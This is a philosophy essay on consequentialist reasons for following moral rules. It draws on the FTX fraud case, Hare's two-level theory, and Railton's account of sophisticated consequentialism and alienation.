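# Consequentialist Reasons to Follow Moral Rules

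## Why would someone who judges acts by their results follow rules?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, whose supporters measure results by the well-being of everyone the act affects. On this view, a lie is right if it would have better results than the truth, so there seems to be little reason to follow moral rules. Yet most consequentialists since the nineteenth century have advised people to tell the truth, keep promises and respect other people's rights, often even when breaking the rule looks better. They justify this advice by appealing to results, but it is not obvious how widely that justification applies.

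### The FTX case

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers bought and kept cryptocurrency, and controlled Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded it. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars of customers' money to prop up Alameda, buy real estate and make political donations. In October 2023 they called as a witness Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and had at times been his girlfriend.

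Godoy and Cohen report for Reuters, in *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies*, that Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian. She said the only moral rule that mattered to him was to do the greatest good for the greatest number, and that he did not think "don't lie" and "don't steal" fit into that framework. She said his outlook gradually changed hers. In *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*, Weiss (2023) reports her saying that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed she would be sending lenders false balance sheets or taking customers' money a few years later.

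InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’* also reports Ellison saying that Bankman-Fried believed people's attempts to justify such rules under utilitarianism "didn't work". If she did say this, it would mean that he had rejected the standard consequentialist defences of honesty, not that he had never come across them. But the Reuters story does not include the sentence, and Weiss contrasts Bankman-Fried with "other utilitarians" without quoting her, so the claim should carry only the weight of a single newspaper account.

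A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The pardon request was still pending when he petitioned the Supreme Court in September. He argues in his petition that there were always enough assets to repay the customers and that they have now been repaid with substantial interest, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The appeals judges had already rejected a defence of this kind. In their view, he harmed the customers the moment he moved their money to Alameda,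 whatever he believed about returning it later, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026). The government has until 16 November to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

The evidence does not support the conclusion that utilitarianism caused the fraud. Ellison was a cooperating witness who had pleaded guilty to seven counts, faced up to 110 years in prison, and told the court that she hoped for a lighter sentence, as Blockworks' *Caroline Ellison told prosecutors SBF might not have known about location* reports. Bankman-Fried's lawyer urged jurors to ask whether witnesses like her were putting a sinister new spin on decisions they had once agreed with. Someone in her position also has a motive to attribute her conduct to her employer's ideas.

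Even Bankman-Fried's own words are ambiguous. White, in *The FTX trial, day eleven*, describes messages that Bankman-Fried sent to a journalist days after the collapse, in which he agreed that "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". He may have meant that he never cared much about doing good and that his utilitarianism was for show. Or he may have meant that he only pretended in public to respect ordinary rules, and that his utilitarianism was sincere.

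The case does supply an argument that a sincere person could hold: only results matter, rules such as "don't steal" do not mention results, and so those rules do not matter. Most utilitarians accept the first step but reject the conclusion. *Arguments for Utilitarianism*, a chapter from an online textbook, gives the usual reason: the common rules against theft, lying and promise-breaking have a clear utilitarian rationale, even though their content is not utilitarian. This is surely right but incomplete, because a person tempted to break a rule is thinking about the present situation, where following even a generally good rule can look harmful.

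### Results, probabilities and two kinds of consequentialist

In a passage that appears in University of Notre Dame's *How do we know what's right?*, the utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends. The textbook chapter *What Makes Things Right* points out that a utilitarian could instead count people getting what they want, even when it does not make them happy. Consequentialists who are not utilitarians may add other goods, such as knowledge or a fair distribution. Little in what follows depends on which list of goods is correct.

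Nobody knows what the results of an act will be before acting, so consequentialists usually advise people to compare expected values. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability of that result.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity could secretly put its reserve into a promising investment. If the investment succeeds, the charity gains 10 units of good. If it fails, the reserve is gone, the secret comes out, and the charity loses 100. A treasurer who puts the chance of success at 95% gets

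0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = +4.5,

so the secret investment looks better than doing nothing, which scores zero. At 90% the sum is 9 − 10 = −1, and it looks worse. The answer changes sign at about 91%. Few people can tell, from the inside, whether they are 95% or 90% sure of something, and here the whole decision hangs on it.

Expected value also explains why a good outcome does not prove that a gamble was justified. During the trial, Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to bring up fundraising news about Anthropic, an AI company, as relevant to his investments. CoinDesk's *Did Caroline Ellison and SBF cook Alameda’s books to save the world?* (2023) reports that Kaplan compared this to robbing the Federal Reserve, spending the money on lottery tickets and winning. His point was legal, but a consequentialist can similarly argue that the tickets were a bad bet when the robber bought them, and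 that winning does not change what the robber had reason to expect.

Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried had spoken of being "happy to" flip a coin with an even chance of destroying the world, a remark that White's *The FTX trial, day five* recounts too. In CoinDesk's version of her testimony, the world would become twice as good if the coin landed the other way. If the present world has a value of 1 and a destroyed world has a value of 0, the flip is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as not flipping. If the prize were even slightly larger, a strict maximiser of expected value would flip, and would flip again the next day on the same terms. After ten flips, the chance that the world still exists is 1 in 1,024. Not every consequentialist thinks expected value is the right guide to gambles like this one, but those who do will find very little reason in the arithmetic itself to refuse.

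Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge acts or rules by their results. Act consequentialists hold that an act is right when no available alternative would have better results. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right when it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. *Understanding Utilitarianism*, an introductory book, notes that Mill's principle focuses on particular actions, while utilitarians have often been more interested in political institutions and codes of moral rules.

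Rule consequentialists have a straightforward reason to follow rules, since on their view the rules determine what is right. Following rules is harder for act consequentialists to justify. If they have a reason to keep a promise when breaking it seems better, that reason must be indirect, based on the results of being someone who follows the rule rather than the results of this one act.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

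Indirect reasons depend on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone thinks about it when acting. A decision procedure is how a person decides what to do.

The best-known statement of the distinction is in R. Eugene Bales's 1971 paper, *Act-Utilitarianism: Account of Right-Making Characteristics or Decision-Making Procedure?* Critics had objected to act utilitarianism on the grounds that nobody can calculate the results of every option before acting. Bales replied that an account of what makes acts right can be correct even if it is useless as a method for identifying right acts.

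Mill had said something close to this in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had objected that there is no time to calculate before acting. Mill answered that humanity has had its entire past to learn how actions tend to turn out, and that sailors take astronomical tables to sea already calculated. Henry Sidgwick argued more explicitly in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that universal happiness can be the standard of right action without being what people should always consciously aim at. If people in fact produce more happiness by acting from other motives, he wrote, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

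The way a person makes decisions has results of its own. Calculating the results of each act takes time and goes wrong in certain ways, and other people notice who does it. An act consequentialist can compare calculating with following rules by the same test as anything else, and may well find that a person who keeps rules does more good over a lifetime than the same person would by calculating each time. An act consequentialist can then consistently decide by rules because of the belief that only results make acts right.

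A naive consequentialist skips this comparison and decides by calculating visible results case by case, wrongly assuming that this decision procedure follows directly from the criterion. It might still be the best procedure for some people or in some situations, but that would have to be shown. The outlook that Ellison attributed to Bankman-Fried in court is naive in this sense, unless he had examined the usual defences of rules and found them inadequate, in which case he was at least attempting the comparison.

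### Rules of thumb and firm rules

Even naive consequentialists have some use for rules of thumb, which save time and carry useful information, such as that honesty usually works out best. But a person drops a rule of thumb whenever it seems not to fit the case, and following a firm rule means keeping to it even when it seems not to fit.

An executive who treats honesty as a firm rule usually acts the same way as one who treats it as a rule of thumb, and both send their lenders honest accounts every quarter. The firm rule offers protection only in situations like Ellison's in June 2022. Crypto prices had fallen, lenders were anxious, and Alameda had borrowed around $10 billion of FTX customers' funds. CoinDesk reports her account that she prepared seven versions of the balance sheet and Bankman-Fried chose the seventh, which disguised the borrowing as long-term loans. In her position, an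 executive with a rule of thumb sees that the truth may sink the company and makes an exception. An executive with a firm rule may see the same danger but sends the true figures anyway.

Many people find the second executive's conduct irrational, at least for a consequentialist. The *Introduction* to an online text on utilitarian method uses the phrase "rule worship" for following and enforcing rules that harm people. It says the same of following a usually reliable rule when one somehow knows for sure that the rule is counterproductive in a particular case. It also claims everyone agrees that, in an extreme case, one ought to lie or break a promise to save lives.

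An advocate of firm rules can accept nearly all of this. The words "somehow know for sure" are important because the executive in June 2022 does not know that the lie will turn out better. The executive is frightened, has a great deal to lose, and only believes that it will. The case for the firm rule is about what happens when people act on how things look to them.

### Four reasons, and the people they are for

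The most obvious indirect reason is that people misjudge results, especially distant and unfamiliar ones. A rule that has worked in many cases may be a better guide to a new case than one person's estimate of the results.

Self-deception biases people's mistakes towards making exceptions, because someone who would gain from an exception tends to look for arguments in its favour and to stop looking once they find one.

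To cooperate, people must rely on one another in advance. Few people will lend money or reveal their plans to someone who breaks promises whenever a better option turns up.

Getting caught in a lie damages the liar's reputation, since people who discover one lie begin to doubt everything else the liar has told them. Getting caught can also harm the wrongdoer's associates. The collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good and then do it, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly associated himself with the movement.

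Critics of utilitarianism often construct cases in which these reasons don't apply. In one from Econlib's *Governing Least*, a parent helps a grown-up son, a well-paid doctor who is careless with money, to organise his receipts. The parent could divert $1,000 of the son's money to a charity where it would do more good, and nobody except the beneficiaries would ever notice. The critic rules out in advance any reply that the true utilitarian theory avoids the case through some special feature, such as following only rules with good consequences.

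This is a fair objection to the criterion of rightness, and an act consequentialist probably has to concede that taking the money is right in the case as stipulated. It is worth much less as advice to parents, because real parents cannot stipulate that no one will ever find out. And if the son had known that his parent was disposed to take the money whenever it seemed safe, he would never have handed over his receipts.

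Still, the case points to a real difficulty, because some people believe their own lives come close to its stipulations. They think they have information that others lack, and they have the means to keep a secret, or enough power that exposure would do them little harm. They may also believe that so much depends on their decision, perhaps the future of civilisation, that they can't be as cautious as an ordinary person. Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to causes he thought could save humanity, and Weiss reports Ellison's testimony that he gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States.

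The four reasons depend on facts about the person deciding, such as how often they err and who can hold them to account, so in principle each could be weaker for people with more knowledge, more power or more at stake than most. But these same circumstances can also make the reasons stronger. High stakes make mistakes more harmful as well as successes more valuable, and powerful people often have fewer colleagues willing to tell them that they are making a mistake. After the collapse, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, publicly condemned the idea that good ends would have excused the fraud, but someone who thinks the ends are large enough will want to know why they would not.

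## Who should calculate and who should follow rules, on Hare's account?

R. M. Hare explained when a utilitarian should calculate and when he should follow rules in a paper, "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism" (1976), and then in a book, *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that people think about morality at two levels. At the intuitive level, they apply fairly simple principles they were brought up to follow, such as "keep your promises". At the critical level, they set those principles aside and work out what would be best for everyone, giving equal weight to equally strong preferences. Hare was an act utilitarian about what makes acts right, but he thought people should make most of their decisions at the intuitive level.

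### Trained principles and full calculation

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, compares a person without trained principles to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and has to decide at every moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. The principles have to be simple because people can't learn very complicated ones. They also have to be general, since no new situation matches an old one in every detail.

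Hare also thought that people should have feelings attached to the principles. In one of his examples, a man is smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage when a guard asks what is in the trunk. The man is certain that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty when he does. Hare thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt. Hare called this feeling compunction. He avoided the phrase "rule of thumb" because a navigator departs from a rule of thumb without qualms, while someone with a good upbringing has qualms even about a justified lie.

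Critical thinking works differently. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, gives an example. I want to park in a driveway where your bicycle is standing. I imagine being you, with your preferences as strong as you feel them, and compare them with mine. I should move the bicycle if you only slightly prefer to leave it there and I badly need the space, but not if you care more than I do. When an act affects many people, I add their preferences together.

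Hare believed that this method follows from the meaning of "ought". On his view, anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about every exactly similar situation, including those in which the roles are reversed. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, replied that Hare had built a moral belief in impartiality into what he presented as an analysis of language. A libertarian can say, without misusing any words, that nobody ought to tax him to feed the poor, and that nobody ought to tax others to feed him if he were poor. Nagel seems right about this, but Hare's case for trained principles does not depend on the argument from language. It applies to anyone who already wants the best results for everyone and wonders how to get them.

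### The archangel and the prole

Hare invented two characters to represent the two levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself, his friends or his family. He needs no trained principles, because he can work out the best act on the spot in any situation. The prole has every human weakness to an extreme degree. The online profile *R.M. Hare* quotes Hare's description of proles as "totally incapable of critical thinking". They must therefore rely on principles that they did not work out for themselves.

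The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that calculating and following rules are roles between which each person learns to alternate, and that Hare did not mean to sort people into castes. Critics have worried that a theory like this could still encourage an elite to calculate in secret while teaching everyone else to obey. In a later remark that McDonough quotes, Hare called the archangel a "device for studying critical thinking" and said that people facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level.

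### Choosing principles for people who will misapply them

One job of critical thinking is to choose the principles that people will use the rest of the time. Hare chose them by their acceptance utility, which is the good that comes of people accepting a principle, taking into account the mistakes they make in applying it. This differs from a principle's observance utility, which is the good that would come of people doing exactly what it says.

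The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses adultery to illustrate the difference between observance utility and acceptance utility. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have a higher observance utility than a flat ban. But some people easily persuade themselves that a marriage is nearly over, and if there are enough of them, the flat ban may have the higher acceptance utility.

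For example, suppose that 100 married people are tempted to have an affair, and that 10 of their marriages really are ending. An affair does 1 unit of good in each of those 10 cases and 5 units of harm in each of the other 90. The total would be +10 if everyone applied the principle with the exception perfectly, and 0 if everyone kept to a flat ban.

Now suppose that 20 of the other 90 people convince themselves that the exception covers them, whereas only 4 of them would have an affair under a flat ban. The totals become

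with the exception: 10 − (20 × 5) = −90,
with the flat ban: 0 − (4 × 5) = −20.

Allowing the exception would do more good than the ban if everyone applied it correctly, but in practice it does more harm. With these numbers, it would have better results than the ban only if fewer than six people misapplied it. The choice therefore depends on how readily people rationalise, which has to be tested by experiment.

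Self-serving reasoning is one of several things that lower a principle's acceptance utility. J. L. Mackie, a critic of Hare, lists six reasons for firm principles in his essay in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984). People lack the time and the information to calculate. They favour themselves and those they love. Even when they reach the right answer, they may be too weak-willed to act on it. Other people may treat a justified exception as a precedent for unjustified ones. And if a morality demands too much, people won't come close to living up to it.

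Nagel objects to Hare's use of this last reason. His review in the London Review of Books notes Hare's admission that he, Hare, would hold more exacting principles if he were as saintly as Mother Teresa. Nagel thinks Hare is letting his own partiality override what impartiality demands. The objection has some force. A teacher choosing principles for a whole society has to take people's limits as given, but an individual who lowers his own standards because he knows he won't meet higher ones may just be excusing himself.

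Hare applied the act-utilitarian test to accepting a principle as well as to acts such as keeping a promise, because both have results. His approach resembles rule consequentialism in choosing principles by the results of accepting them, but he did not think that the chosen principles make acts right.

### When to leave the rules

Hare allows people to move to the critical level in three situations: when principles conflict, when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it, and when people are choosing which principles to adopt or teach. His example of a conflict is a father who has promised his children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for one afternoon and wants to see Oxford. Hare thinks consulting his intuitions won't help the father decide which duty matters more, because the same upbringing produced his intuitions about both.

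It's hard to limit these occasions. Every situation is new in some respect, so it always makes sense to ask whether the old principle fits. Hare accepts this in his lecture, saying that if the question can arise when principles conflict, it can arise in any case, and that to pretend otherwise is "mere intellectual sloth". People stay at the intuitive level because they themselves judge that they would calculate badly.

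That judgment is difficult to make about oneself. People can often tell when they lack time or information, but usually not when they lack impartiality. Hare says it is easy to persuade ourselves that a lie to get out of trouble will do us a great deal of good and others little harm, when the indirect harms are much greater than the gains. He calls this "cooking" one's critical thinking. Feeling like an archangel is not evidence of being one, because someone who has cooked his thinking feels just as he would if he had reasoned honestly.

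Some outward signs work a little better. Hare reserved critical thinking for what he called a cool hour, when a person has time to collect the facts and is detached enough not to be tempted. People can check whether they have a deadline or stand to gain from the answer. Ellison was very far from a cool hour when she prepared Alameda's balance sheet in June 2022.

### The sheriff and the mob

Critics of utilitarianism have often used the case of a sheriff facing a mob that is about to kill five prisoners for a murder. The sheriff knows that none of them did it, but he can't find the murderer. If he frames and hangs another innocent man, the mob will go home. An archangel who knew all this for certain, and knew that the truth would never come out, would apparently hang the innocent man.

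A real sheriff has to estimate these things. The hanging kills one person. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the truth comes out, and that this would do as much harm as ten deaths, because nobody would trust the courts and later mobs would know that threats work. The expected harm is then 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 deaths. Since the hanging can save at most five people, the sheriff must be more than 80% sure that it will save them. This requires that the mob intends to kill all five, that the hanging would satisfy it, and that there is no better option, such as moving the prisoners at night. If he is 90% sure of each, and the three are independent, he is only 73% sure of them all, which is not enough. Fear, and perhaps an upcoming election, may also bias his estimates.

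Hare made the same point about a surgeon who could save two patients by killing a friendless man for his organs. The surgeon would need to be very sure that the man had no connections and that nobody would talk. McDonough quotes Hare as saying that such a high probability "will not be forthcoming in many actual situations, if any at all".

So a utilitarian choosing principles for sheriffs in advance would probably want the sheriffs to be incapable of even considering judicial murder. The horror most people feel at the sheriff's plan is then what a good utilitarian upbringing ought to produce, and it's hard to see how that horror can also refute utilitarianism. To critics who add enough stipulations to make the hanging really best, Hare replied that our intuitions developed in the normal world and have no authority in a fantastic one. Nagel grants much of this and thinks Hare's utilitarianism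 would be very unlikely to justify obvious atrocities in practice, though he adds that people have often defended atrocities with spurious utilitarian reasoning.

But the sheriff also seems to meet Hare's conditions for calculating. His duty to protect his prisoners conflicts with his duty not to hang an innocent man, and the situation is very unusual. If he takes this as permission to calculate, the hanging is no longer unthinkable to him.

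I think the best answer open to Hare is that someone should think critically about lynch mobs beforehand, when they can do so calmly, and the sheriff at the jail door should rely on the result. But if hanging the man ever really would save the five, the well-trained sheriff will let them die, and by Hare's criterion he will have done the wrong thing. Hare has to say that such sheriffs still do more good overall than sheriffs who calculate at the door.

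### Can a rule bind someone who knows it is a device?

Mackie and Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, doubted that anyone could think in the way this answer requires. The sheriff is supposed to believe that he must never hang an innocent man, while knowing that the only reason for this belief is that sheriffs who hold it get better results. With the mob outside, he would naturally ask whether this belief will get better results tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mere rule of thumb as "a paper shield against temptation", and the worry is that Hare's principles become rules of thumb as soon as people understand what they are for.

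Hare replied that a military commander can think at the same time about tactical details, the aim of victory, and the principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. This shows that people can keep a goal and principles in mind together. But a good commander will split his forces if he sees that this would win the battle, and he won't feel guilty about it. He treats his principles as rules of thumb, which Hare said moral principles should not be.

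Hare has a better reply, which appeals to compunction. The man at the Berlin border still feels his dislike of lying even though he knows where it came from. Williams answered that such responses are "a way of seeing the situation", and more than feelings that happen to steer people well. On his view, someone who sees a betrayal as wrong in itself can't at the same time see that response as a means to satisfying preferences. Nagel similarly finds it implausible that our revulsion at personal betrayal is just a product of useful training.

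Williams and Nagel may well be right that Hare misdescribes what loyal people care about, but it doesn't follow that nobody can knowingly keep to a useful rule. A recovering alcoholic knows that one drink at a wedding would probably do little harm. He also knows that the rule "never drink" is meant to stop him from acting on that judgment. Understanding the rule's purpose gives him a reason not to reconsider whether to drink. The sheriff can think about his own rule in the same way.

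This works only while a person believes his own judgment is unreliable. Someone who thinks he is unusually rational and unbiased will assume that rules meant to guard against errors of judgment are for other people. Compunction might still hold him back, but it can wear away, as Ellison's seems to have done at Alameda.

### How often do principles conflict?

McDonough argues that people would need the critical level all the time, though Hare wrote as though they would rarely need it. The principles in any reasonably varied set will often conflict, and many don't specify how to apply them. "Return the book today" is clear enough, but "be loyal to your friends" leaves open what loyalty requires. Distrusting exaggerated testimony is usually sensible, but McDonough gives the example of a judge who applied this rule too mechanically. The judge dismissed a child's testimony of sexual abuse because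 the child, asked how often it had happened, answered "millions of times".

McDonough thinks this puts Hare in a dilemma. If people nearly always apply trained rules, they will be as obtuse as the judge. If they go to the critical level whenever the rules run out, they will become ordinary act utilitarians and reach all the conclusions that the two levels were supposed to avoid. Their training will also conflict with their theory. Hare discusses a father who can pull either his son or a distinguished surgeon from a burning aircraft. The surgeon would go on to save many lives, but Hare expects the father to save his son, because he has rightly learned to put his family first. McDonough finds it "schizophrenic" that a good upbringing should lead someone to do what his own theory tells him is wrong.

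The dilemma between calculating and following rules leaves out much ordinary judgment. The philosopher J. O. Urmson, whom McDonough cites, pointed out that the father who promised his children a picnic can weigh their disappointment against his friend's without blindly following a rule or calculating the preferences of everyone affected. Hare distrusted such weighing because it has no definite method, but he could have accepted it as another skill that people learn by practice and can check afterwards.

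It also matters which principles conflict. "Don't lie", "don't steal" and "don't kill" rarely conflict with one another, because a person can usually obey all three by declining to act. Duties to help cause most of the conflicts, since there is always more help to give than anyone can manage. An executive at Alameda could have told the lenders the truth and left the customers' money alone. The pressure to do otherwise came from the thought of the harm that the company's collapse would do. McDonough is probably right about how often conflicts arise, but most of them are about whom to help and how much. Firm prohibitions come under pressure less often, mainly when breaking one looks like the only way to prevent something terrible.

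When people do have to think critically, they may not do it well. In his essay for Frey's collection, Mackie argues that human beings cannot take the archangel's point of view, because nobody can know what it is like to be each of the present and future people whom a choice of principles will affect, or feel as they feel. He argues that anyone who tries will mistake guesswork for utilitarian calculation. He suggests that groups with different interests and traditions should instead work out their common principles by negotiation and debate.

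Hare agreed that only a perfect being could do critical thinking perfectly. But he said that intuitions cannot justify themselves, so people have to do critical thinking as best they can. He also said he had never meant them to do it without talking to other people about their interests and views. On either view, someone who settles a hard case alone and in secret has left out much of what good moral thinking requires.

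### The highly unusual case

Someone who sees enormous stakes in a decision would appeal to Hare's clause about highly unusual cases. He might believe that the future of civilisation depends on his decision, and that he would have to deceive people to get it right. He can point out that ordinary life, where little depends on any one lie, shaped his principle of honesty, and he can say that nobody has been in his situation before. His principle of honesty also conflicts with his principle of preventing catastrophe.

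Hare's point about probability gives much less protection when the stakes are very high. The sheriff needed to be more than 80% sure because he was risking the equivalent of four lives to save five. If the same gamble could save five million, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough. A person who thinks the stakes are that high needs only to believe there is some small chance he is right, rather than claim an archangel's certainty, and it is very hard to talk anyone out of that belief. He might, however, have the costs wrong too, since an unprecedented situation makes both his estimates and his principles less reliable, and a deception on that scale could itself do enormous harm.

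Hare did not say how unusual a case has to be, or who should decide whether it is unusual enough. In practice, the person who wants the exception decides. "Calculate when the case is highly unusual" is also a principle that people accept and misapply, so it should have to pass the test of acceptance utility too. The man who wants an affair thinks that his marriage is a special case. Bankman-Fried, if he sincerely thought that his donations might help to save humanity, could have thought that Alameda's balance sheet was a special case, and so could someone in his position who was right about the stakes.

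## Can a consequentialist have commitments that calculation does not override?

Hare's defence of trained principles works best for people who distrust their own judgment. But sometimes a person correctly sees that breaking a commitment would do more good. The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), argued that even then a consequentialist may have good reason to be the kind of person who keeps the commitment. His main examples come from marriage and friendship, but the argument extends to honesty.

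### Two devoted husbands

Railton describes a husband, John, who is unusually attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend remarks on this, John says that people should help one another when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Anne might be hurt to hear this, because so little of his answer is about her in particular. Railton calls John alienated, meaning that John views his wife, and even his own affection for her, from a distance.

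Juan is just as attentive to his wife, Linda, but he says he does things for her because he loves her. He brings up the wider world only when a friend asks about all the needier people he could help. He then says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that those who try to save it by themselves burn out.

Juan also appeals to results when someone presses him, but unlike John, he responds directly to Linda's needs. On Railton's account, people value something for its own sake when it gives them reasons that don't depend on some other concern. They needn't value it above everything else. A man can be committed in this way to both his wife and his child, though at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict.

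Railton uses the two husbands to separate two views. Subjective consequentialism prescribes a decision procedure: whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. Objective consequentialism gives a criterion of rightness, on which the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the person decides. A sophisticated consequentialist, as Juan seems to be, is committed to leading the life that does the most good but has no special attachment to any way of making decisions.

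A consequentialist will often have reason not to deliberate about results. A timid employee may know that if he thinks about whether to ask for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker must not reflect on the value of concentrating. Railton also describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to devote himself to the game itself, and he comes to love it. He still wants to win and would have dropped the new attitude if his play had got worse, but his love of the game is real.

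Changing what one cares about is a bigger step than adopting a useful rule. *The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that someone can follow rules purely as a strategy and still want nothing except the best results. Sophisticated utilitarians come to want other things for their own sake. Hare's pupils, who feel guilty about a justified lie, perhaps fall somewhere between the two.

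### The trip to see Linda

Juan and Linda work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he decides to make an extra trip. The fare would pay for a well in a drought-stricken village if he gave it to Oxfam instead. Railton stipulates that the donation would do more good, even counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but he goes to see Linda anyway.

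Juan acts wrongly by the objective criterion. But he would write the cheque only if he were less devoted to Linda, and a less devoted Juan might become cynical and self-centred and do less good in the end. Suppose that the devoted Juan makes 20 such trips in his life, and that each does 5 units less good than the donation would have done, for a total loss of 100 units. Suppose also that a less devoted Juan would make all 20 donations but do 300 units less good in the rest of his life. The world is then 200 units better off with the devoted Juan, even though he acts wrongly 20 times.

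It would be better still if Juan were fully devoted and also wrote the cheque whenever that did more good, but Railton replies that people can't adjust their characters so finely. He makes the same point about emergencies. People who have learned to help at once will sometimes make mistakes that a moment's thought would have prevented, but they can't train themselves to be quick only when quickness is best. Railton's argument holds even if staying home once wouldn't damage Juan's character or weaken his love for Linda, because a man who loves her that much won't stay home.

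Many people will find it hard to believe that Juan does anything wrong. Railton answers that "not right" here means only that a better act was available. He suspects that people are objecting to the sort of husband who would stay at home and write the cheque. He also separates whether an act is wrong from whether to blame the person who did it. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* came out in the same year, called such acts blameless wrongdoing.

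A consequentialist could avoid this odd verdict by saying that acts are right when they come from the best character, or when the best rules allow them. Railton rejects both moves, because they would count an act as right even when another available act would do more good. He also rejects Sidgwick's claim that a utilitarian must condemn anyone who knowingly does less good than they could. If the person's beliefs are correct, the act is indeed wrong, but it doesn't follow that the person ought to have had a different character.

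### From devotion to honesty

Juan's devotion is "sturdy" in Railton's sense, because it sometimes leads him to do what he knows is not for the best. Railton says commitments to rules can be sturdy in the same way. Suppose an auditor finds that a hospital's accounts hide a loss. She correctly predicts that approving them would keep the hospital open until a grant arrives, but she still refuses to sign. Her refusal is wrong by the objective criterion, but an auditor who would sign in this case would also sign whenever she thought enough good would come of it, and she may do much more harm over her career. The same could be true of a surgeon who won't operate on a competent patient without consent, even when he correctly predicts that the patient would be grateful afterwards.

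Unlike the recovering alcoholic, who keeps his rule because he doubts his judgment about the next drink, the auditor can keep hers even when she is certain, and correct, about the case in front of her.

The argument is probably weaker for honesty than for marriage, because people may be able to make exceptions to honesty and otherwise remain honest. It's hard to imagine loving someone fully while checking each visit against the price of a well, but many people bluff at poker or praise a dreadful meal without falsifying accounts. Whether someone could be reliably honest except when a life was at stake, and could recognise those occasions, is a question for psychology. If someone could, Railton would have to prefer that character to one that never lies.

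The answer may also vary from person to person. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* (Woodcock, 2010) discusses Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, whose co-workers say he has had very few close relationships. When a former colleague accepted a delay in introducing air bags, Nader attacked her publicly and said that deaths on the highway mattered more than loyalty. He had campaigned for more than 50 years without burning out. If Juan were like Nader, he might do more good by writing the cheque every time. Woodcock says Nader may be an anomaly, but his example will still encourage people who think they are exceptional.

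### Is a conditional commitment a real one?

Juan's devotion is conditional. He doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but Railton says that he "would seek to lead a different sort of life" if he thought his own morally indefensible. This counterfactual condition doesn't describe what Juan thinks about when he buys his ticket.

In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this condition spoils the relationship. Railton had moved the concern for results out of Juan's motives and into a disposition that governs his relationships, but they reply that this disposition is itself the problem. In their view, a man who is ready to leave his friends whenever he could do more good without them is a poor friend, even if he never thinks of leaving.

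Railton had anticipated something like this. He says that even very strong commitments have conditions, and that affection naturally changes when a friend moves far away or grows too predictable. He therefore asks whether the particular condition would ruin the relationship. Juan's condition comes from his moral character, which may be part of what Linda loves in him. This reply is good if the condition rarely applies, but much weaker if Juan has to leave as soon as he finds a better use for his time, which for anyone living comfortably in a world with so much poverty would be almost at once.

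Elinor Mason's *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998) limits how often the condition applies. If people who are ready to leave their friends are alienated from them, and real friendship is worth having, then a consequentialist should not be ready to leave. On her reading, the condition applies to a person's general disposition to have friends rather than to each friendship. Woodcock recounts her example of Sam, who contracts a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar. Sam should give up the disposition altogether, but people in ordinary circumstances can keep theirs without checking each friendship.

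Robert Card objected that on this view someone could not drop one friend who was drawing him into crime without giving up friendship altogether. Woodcock adds the case of a friend in financial trouble who asks for help embezzling money from innocent investors. One should obviously refuse, and can still have other friends after doing so. This is a serious problem for a rigid disposition to be loyal, and it has some bearing on FTX, where the executives were close and some lived together.

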